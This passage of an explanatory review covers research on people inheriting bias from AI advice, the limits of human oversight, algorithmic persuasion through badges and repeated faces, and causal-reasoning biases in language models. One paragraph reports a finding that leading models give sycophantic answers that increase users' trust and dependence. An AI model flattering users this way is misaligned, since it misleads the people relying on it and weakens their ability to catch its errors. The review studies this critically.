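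It also doesn't seem to stop people from applying the AI's error to new cases. In the first two experiments, the information participants received made no detectable difference to how they classified the evenly split images. Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Evidence from other groups

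Independent researchers have found that biased advice also affects experts. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some received advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

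Participants without advice showed no such bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men. The odds were also about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts showed similar effects. When the system only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, neither group became biased, partly because both largely ignored the biased model's flags. Clinicians did make some use of flags from an unbiased model. The wording of advice may therefore matter more than the warning experiments suggest, but Adam and colleagues did not test what participants did after the advice stopped.

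Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, come closer to testing whether people inherit an AI's bias. They first asked people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group themselves before seeing the network's answer. The share they judged "more sad" rose gradually, from 50% before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

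Participants had not yet seen the network's answer to the faces in front of them, so they must have learned a tendency from its earlier answers rather than copied its answer. This supports Vicente and Matute's learning explanation. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. They underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

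In both tasks, people were still receiving the AI's advice when they were tested. A further experiment tested people after they had seen images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Participants who had seen its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, while those who had seen abstract patterns did not.

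None of these experiments tests whether people keep a current language model's errors after a conversation with it. These models also give reasons for their answers, which could expose their mistakes or make them more convincing. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that leading models often give sycophantic answers, and that these increase users' trust and dependence. Sycophancy may therefore make people more willing to accept a model's errors, but these findings do not show that people repeat those errors later.

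### Can a human overseer correct the system?

Lawmakers often rely on people to catch an AI system's errors, as the European Union does in its AI Act of 2024. Vicente and Matute describe Article 14 of the Act as requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the human overseer can understand their strengths and limits, interpret their output and override it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, which means following its advice even when one's own judgment would have been better.

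Noticing that an AI makes errors does not seem to be enough to stop people from following them. In the third warning experiment, 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed errors, and these participants estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate. The warned group still misclassified a third of the critical images. Because of bias inheritance, switching off a faulty system may leave the work to people who have picked up its errors. An organisation could test its overseers by including cases where it knows the advice is wrong and counting how many they catch. It could also have them do some cases unaided and check their accuracy.

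Evidence from real systems is harder to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. They also report that only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest over-reliance but don't establish it, because the officials may have been right to agree about most prisoners, and a reoffending rate of 18% may still be high compared with that of other prisoners.

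The tissue task may also make human oversight look worse than it is. Participants had little at stake, and they were so accurate on their own that the AI could hardly help them. When a system outperforms its users, the users who overrule it more often may make more mistakes overall. These experiments don't establish whether human oversight does more good than harm, but they do show that it can fail even when the error is easy to see.

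### Is this a causal illusion?

The tissue images come from a 2020 study of causal illusions by Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute, and such illusions may also affect how people judge AI advice. Suppose the advice is the potential cause and a correct decision is the outcome. Someone who always takes the advice never sees how they would do alone, so they may credit the adviser with successes they would have had anyway, much like someone who takes a remedy for every cold. If they usually succeed, cause density and outcome density are both high, and the illusion should be strong.

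The 2023 experiments offer a hint of this. In the second, people with the labels classified about 94% of the first 60 images correctly, compared with about 99% for people without them, so the contingency between advice and success was slightly negative (about −0.045). Yet participants who made more errors on the critical images tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.64). However, they may have followed the AI more because they trusted it more, and the correlation disappeared in the third experiment.

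Bias inheritance is probably not a causal illusion. People in a contingency judgment task see whether each patient recovers, but the medical students, for instance, never learned whether their diagnoses were right. They could learn only which label went with which kind of image, and that relation was real, since the critical images always had the same wrong label. Their mistake was to treat the label as the correct diagnosis, which is more like learning a false rule from a teacher than seeing a cause in a coincidence.

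None of these experiments asked people to compare results with and without the advice and judge whether it improved decisions. A direct test could show participants 100 fictitious diagnoses, each marked with whether the doctor consulted an AI system and whether the diagnosis proved correct. In one condition, the doctor would be right in 60 of the 80 cases with the system and 15 of the 20 without it. The success rate would be 75% either way, a null contingency. In the other condition, the doctor would consult the system in only 20 cases, with the same success rates. Participants would then rate the system's effect on a scale from −100 (makes diagnoses worse) to 100 (makes them better).

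If causal illusions extend to AI advice, ratings should be higher in the first condition. Other groups could read the same records with a human colleague in place of the AI, to show whether the AI label matters. In an active version, participants would make the diagnoses themselves and choose when to consult the system, while the experimenter fixed the success rate in advance. Some would have to work without the system on half of the cases and see those results too. If they then rated the system lower and consulted it less when free to choose, that would be good evidence that a causal illusion had been sustaining their reliance on it.

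## Can algorithms exploit people's cognitive biases?

Unlike the faulty advisers in those experiments, which served nobody's interests, a political campaign or a dating site gains when people make the choices it wants. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) tested whether an algorithm could steer people's preferences by openly recommending someone or by covertly making a face familiar.

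### Recommending a face, or repeating it

All four experiments began with a personality questionnaire and the trick from the undergraduates' lesson, a supposedly personal report that was the same for everyone. Most participants found the report fairly accurate, which gave the algorithm some credibility. They then looked at 32 or 40 photographs, supposedly so that the algorithm could learn more about them. After that, they saw eight faces and rated, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to vote for each person or, in the dating version, to message them. There was no real algorithm, and the researchers chose four of the eight faces as targets, varying the choice so that the targets were no more attractive overall than the other faces.

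In the explicit version, the targets carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility". In the covert version, they had already appeared four or five times among the earlier photographs, while the other four faces were new. The repetition relied on familiarity bias, the tendency to like and trust things we have seen before. Agudo and Matute describe familiarity as a useful shortcut that sometimes misleads, as when people trust a famous actor's opinion on vaccines. Participants could notice that faces were recurring, so the method was covert only in that nobody presented the repetition as a recommendation.

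Participants in the first two experiments were Spanish speakers recruited through Twitter, and the other two experiments ran in English on Prolific, a platform for online studies. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations (d), between target faces and other faces.

| Experiment | Setting | Method | Participants | d | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politics | Explicit | 219 | 0.56 | Yes |
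| 2 | Politics | Covert | 218 | 0.11 | No |
| 3 | Dating | Explicit | 94 | 0.24 | No |
| 3 | Dating | Covert | 90 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | Politics | Explicit | 100 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 4 | Politics | Covert | 102 | 0.26 | No |
| 4 | Dating | Explicit | 98 | 0.21 | No |
| 4 | Dating | Covert | 100 | 0.41 | Yes |

Experiments 1 and 3 also had control groups, totaling 318 people, who saw neither badges nor repeated faces and showed no preference for the targets. Agudo and Matute conclude that explicit recommendations work in politics and covert persuasion works in dating. They speculate that people will accept an algorithm's opinion on voting because voting seems more objective, while attraction seems personal.

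The results are less clear-cut than that. In the third experiment the two methods had the same effect size, and the test for a difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.087). Three of the four non-significant results in the table would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. The best evidence that the setting matters is a small but statistically significant interaction in the fourth experiment (p = 0.018). Probably both methods work to some extent in both settings, and the setting affects which works better.

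Following the badge may have been rational, since participants otherwise knew nothing about these people except their faces. The experiments also can't show whether the flattering personality report made people more compliant, because every group received it. Nor can they show whether an algorithm persuades better than a person would, because no group got the same recommendation from a human matchmaker.

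### Would real systems persuade more?

Agudo and Matute argue that if such a simple, fictitious algorithm can influence people, the sophisticated ones they encounter online can "surely" have a much stronger influence. Companies have personal data and can test thousands of variations on millions of users until they find what works, whereas academic psychologists test a few hundred people at a time.

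Two studies they cite give some idea of what real systems can do. During the 2010 US congressional election, an experiment on 61 million Facebook users showed people photographs of friends who had already voted. The researchers estimated that this increased turnout by about 60,000 people directly and another 280,000 indirectly. That many voters could decide a close election, but the direct effect was only about one user in a thousand, and it concerned whether people voted, not whom they voted for. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson came closer to testing people's choice of candidate by giving 4,556 undecided voters search results ordered to favour one candidate. They reported that this shifted voting preferences by 20%, and up to 85% of participants showed no awareness of the manipulation.

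Neither result depended on a personality profile. Agudo and Matute did not use one in their experiments, and they assigned the badges without regard to participants' answers. If anything, this suggests that a recommendation may only need to seem personal. Finding out what personal data add would require comparing real personalised recommendations with fake ones that look the same.

Rating strangers' photographs also leaves out most of what makes people hard to persuade. Participants had no earlier opinion of the candidates and no party to be loyal to, nobody argued for the other side, and their answers had no consequences. Agudo and Matute acknowledge that their algorithm probably could not get a committed left-wing or right-wing voter to switch sides. The case for concern is stronger when it rests on scale, because a platform with enough users can change an outcome by shifting a small fraction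 of them, even if the effect on each person is no larger than in the laboratory.

### How human biases get into the systems

People can also pass their biases on to machines. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review that Agudo and Matute co-authored, describes three ways this can happen, which need different kinds of evidence.

One way cognitive biases can enter an AI system is through the people who build it. Developers may treat the data they have as typical of the world, which the review attributes to representativeness bias, the habit of judging by resemblance to a familiar example. It cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that some face datasets were up to 86% white and that commercial systems could misclassify black women's gender about a third of the time. The harm is well documented, but the psychological explanation is less so. Developers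 may know that their data are unrepresentative and use them because they are cheap, and the review itself mentions that Western datasets are easily available. The evidence on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks, is more direct. Software testers tend to design tests that show a program working rather than tests that might break it, and in data from two companies this tendency predicted most of the defects. Those studies looked at software in general, not AI.

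A company can also exploit a bias deliberately. The review's example is Booking.com. A 2017 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that the lowest score a guest could give a hotel on the site was 2.5, although the site led people to believe that scores could be lower. The review only presumes that the company did this on purpose. It describes the case as anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first number one sees. But a minimum of 2.5 raises the average even if every guest judges the hotel without bias, because the worst hotels cannot get the scores they deserve. The one-sided rating scale in the drug experiments creates the same sort of artefact. The minimum mainly misleads people who read the scores later and assume that the scale starts lower.

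The third route is a feedback loop. People click mostly on the first few search results, partly because they are first. A system that treats clicks as a sign of quality will keep those results at the top. Suppose two articles are equally good and the upper one gets 70 clicks out of 100 because of its position. The system keeps it on top, and it gets 70 clicks out of 100 again the next day. The system never collects data on how the lower article does in first place, so it can't compare the two fairly. Its designers can easily supply the missing data by making it swap the articles now and then.

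The review gives examples of such loops but no measurements. Glickman and Sharot measured part of one in an experiment with sad and happy faces. A neural network amplified a small human bias and then passed it on to new people, but the researchers didn't train a second network on those people's answers.

### Is a bad proxy a causal illusion?

The review directly links one example to causal illusions. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that helped guide the medical care of about 200 million people a year. It was meant to find patients who needed extra care, but it used their health-care costs as a stand-in for that need. Because less money had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients, black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

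According to the review, race was a hidden third variable behind the relation between cost and need. The review compares this with inferring that growing taller makes children more knowledgeable, when both increase with age. The comparison is not very close, because sicker patients tend to cost more, so cost and need would be related even if race made no difference to spending. Race distorted that relation, so that the same cost meant more illness in a black patient.

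The case also does not fit the laboratory definition of a causal illusion. The contingency between cost and need was not null, and the designers only had to assume that cost was a good enough measure of need, not that cost caused need or that need alone caused cost. The algorithm may have predicted costs very accurately. The mistake is more like misjudging which patients in the drug task have recovered than misjudging whether the drug made them recover. The one real similarity is that people who check only whether the predicted costs were right will not see the evidence that would correct them. But this is true of many errors, and calling them all causal illusions would make the term much less useful.

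### Do language models have causal illusions?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up causal illusions from it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave the contingency judgment task to three models from 2024. They wrote 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patient records and asked the models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Every set had a null contingency, meaning that recovery was equally likely with or without the treatment. In one set, 26 of 32 patients took the medicine, and half of each group recovered.

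GPT-4o-Mini rated the treatments 76 on average, Claude-3.5-Sonnet 41 and Gemini-1.5-Pro 33. The correct rating was 0, which GPT-4o-Mini never gave, Claude gave 5% of the time and Gemini 21%. The models rated invented medicines no lower than real treatments such as paracetamol for fever, which a model could reasonably rate above 0 from general knowledge, so that knowledge does not explain the result.

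A more serious gap is that the experiment included no treatments that worked. A model that ignored the records and always answered 50 would appear to have an illusion, and 50 was the median answer for both Claude and Gemini. The models also had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the two recovery rates and compare them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that the models may avoid extreme numbers, as people do. They still take the results as support for the view that language models repeat causal language without understanding it. This doesn't follow, because most people fail the same task despite having a concept of cause.

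Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on a related problem. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, they compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about another, and then chose a teammate from either. The ratio of good acts to bad was nine to four in both communities. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, close to an even split, but the models chose it only 15% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap between them and people from 31 percentage points to 20.

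Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the unbiased answer, but there is a case for preferring the larger community. Someone who allows for small samples by adding one imagined good act and one imagined bad act to each community would estimate the share of good acts at 19/28 (67.9%) in the larger community and 10/15 (66.7%) in the smaller one. That small difference is enough to decide a forced choice. The argument is harder to make for a further test, in which the larger community behaved slightly worse and the four models tested still mostly chose it.

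People and models in the study also rated whether two events were connected, such as a colleague's burst of emails and a promotion decision, when the evidence was ambiguous. On a scale where 4 meant "uncertain", people averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. Four of the models were tested further, and their ratings fell to about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection. So these four did respond to evidence, but when it was unclear, the models leaned towards a causal explanation more than people did.

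However, models do not simply copy human errors about causes. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) told more than 20 models that either of two independent causes could produce an effect, then asked how likely each cause or the effect was in various situations. If a cellar is flooded and a plumber finds a burst pipe, heavy rain becomes a less likely explanation. People typically adjust too little for this. Most of the models adjusted much more, and most also avoided the human mistake of treating one cause as evidence for the other. But they gave less weight than people did to unmentioned causes. In the drug task, an unmentioned cause is what cures the patients, so giving such causes less weight could make a causal illusion worse. Dettki and colleagues did not test that, because they told the models what caused what instead of having them infer it from cases.

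The high ratings from the 2024 models are therefore weak evidence about current models. A better test would mix useless treatments with effective and harmful ones, and let the models calculate before they answer. If their ratings then followed the contingency, the earlier results would look more like a product of the answer format than a causal illusion.

### What Matute recommends

Matute worries most that people and machines will make each other worse. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, she says she is very worried about the start of a loop that "will be very difficult to get out of." She makes recommendations about education, research, data and regulation.

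Agudo and Matute consider it critically important to teach people not to follow algorithms blindly, and Matute told Scientific American that everyone needs to know much more about how AI systems work. But knowing more may not be enough, because the participants who noticed the AI's mistakes often followed them anyway. Lessons about AI might need to be as specific as the school workshops on causal illusions, for instance by having people check a system's advice on cases where they can find out the answer. Even then, schools would have trouble keeping their lessons current, since companies can change their methods much faster.

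Matute also wants more public research. Internet companies experiment on millions of users, often without informed consent, and keep most of the results private. According to the abstract of one of her lectures, published by the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, software audits are not enough, and researchers must also test how AI influences the people who use it. In another lecture, reported by the Universidad de Burgos, she called for a deep and calm debate that would include psychology, law, economics and ethics as well as the technical disciplines. One objection is that public research on which methods persuade best also teaches people how to use them. This matters less if the large companies already know, as Agudo and Matute believe, but smaller operators could still learn from it. Experiments with a few hundred volunteers also cannot show how a platform affects its users. To study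 that, outsiders would need access to the platform's records, which users may not want them to have.

Agudo and Matute call for a public debate about who should own the data that makes persuasive algorithms effective. But their own experiments suggest that ownership rules would only partly help, because a badge and a few repeated photographs changed people's ratings without using any personal data except, in the dating version, whether they preferred men or women. Such rules might limit personalised persuasion, but they would not stop a site from repeatedly showing everyone the same face.

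The University of Deusto's announcement of the experiments by Vicente and Matute called for evidence-based regulation that covers the psychology of working with AI as well as its technical features. Agudo and Matute had warned that making AI more trustworthy is only part of the solution, because people who trust it more may also check it less. But good evidence takes years, and they say academics are far slower than the companies they study. The evidence so far may also be too artificial to write rules from. Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard dermatologist, told Scientific American that the design of the bias-inheritance experiments was "almost flawless" as psychology but that the experiments had very limited implications for doctors and the AI tools they use. Regulators could get more relevant evidence by requiring companies to test how their systems influence users and to let independent researchers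 check the results.
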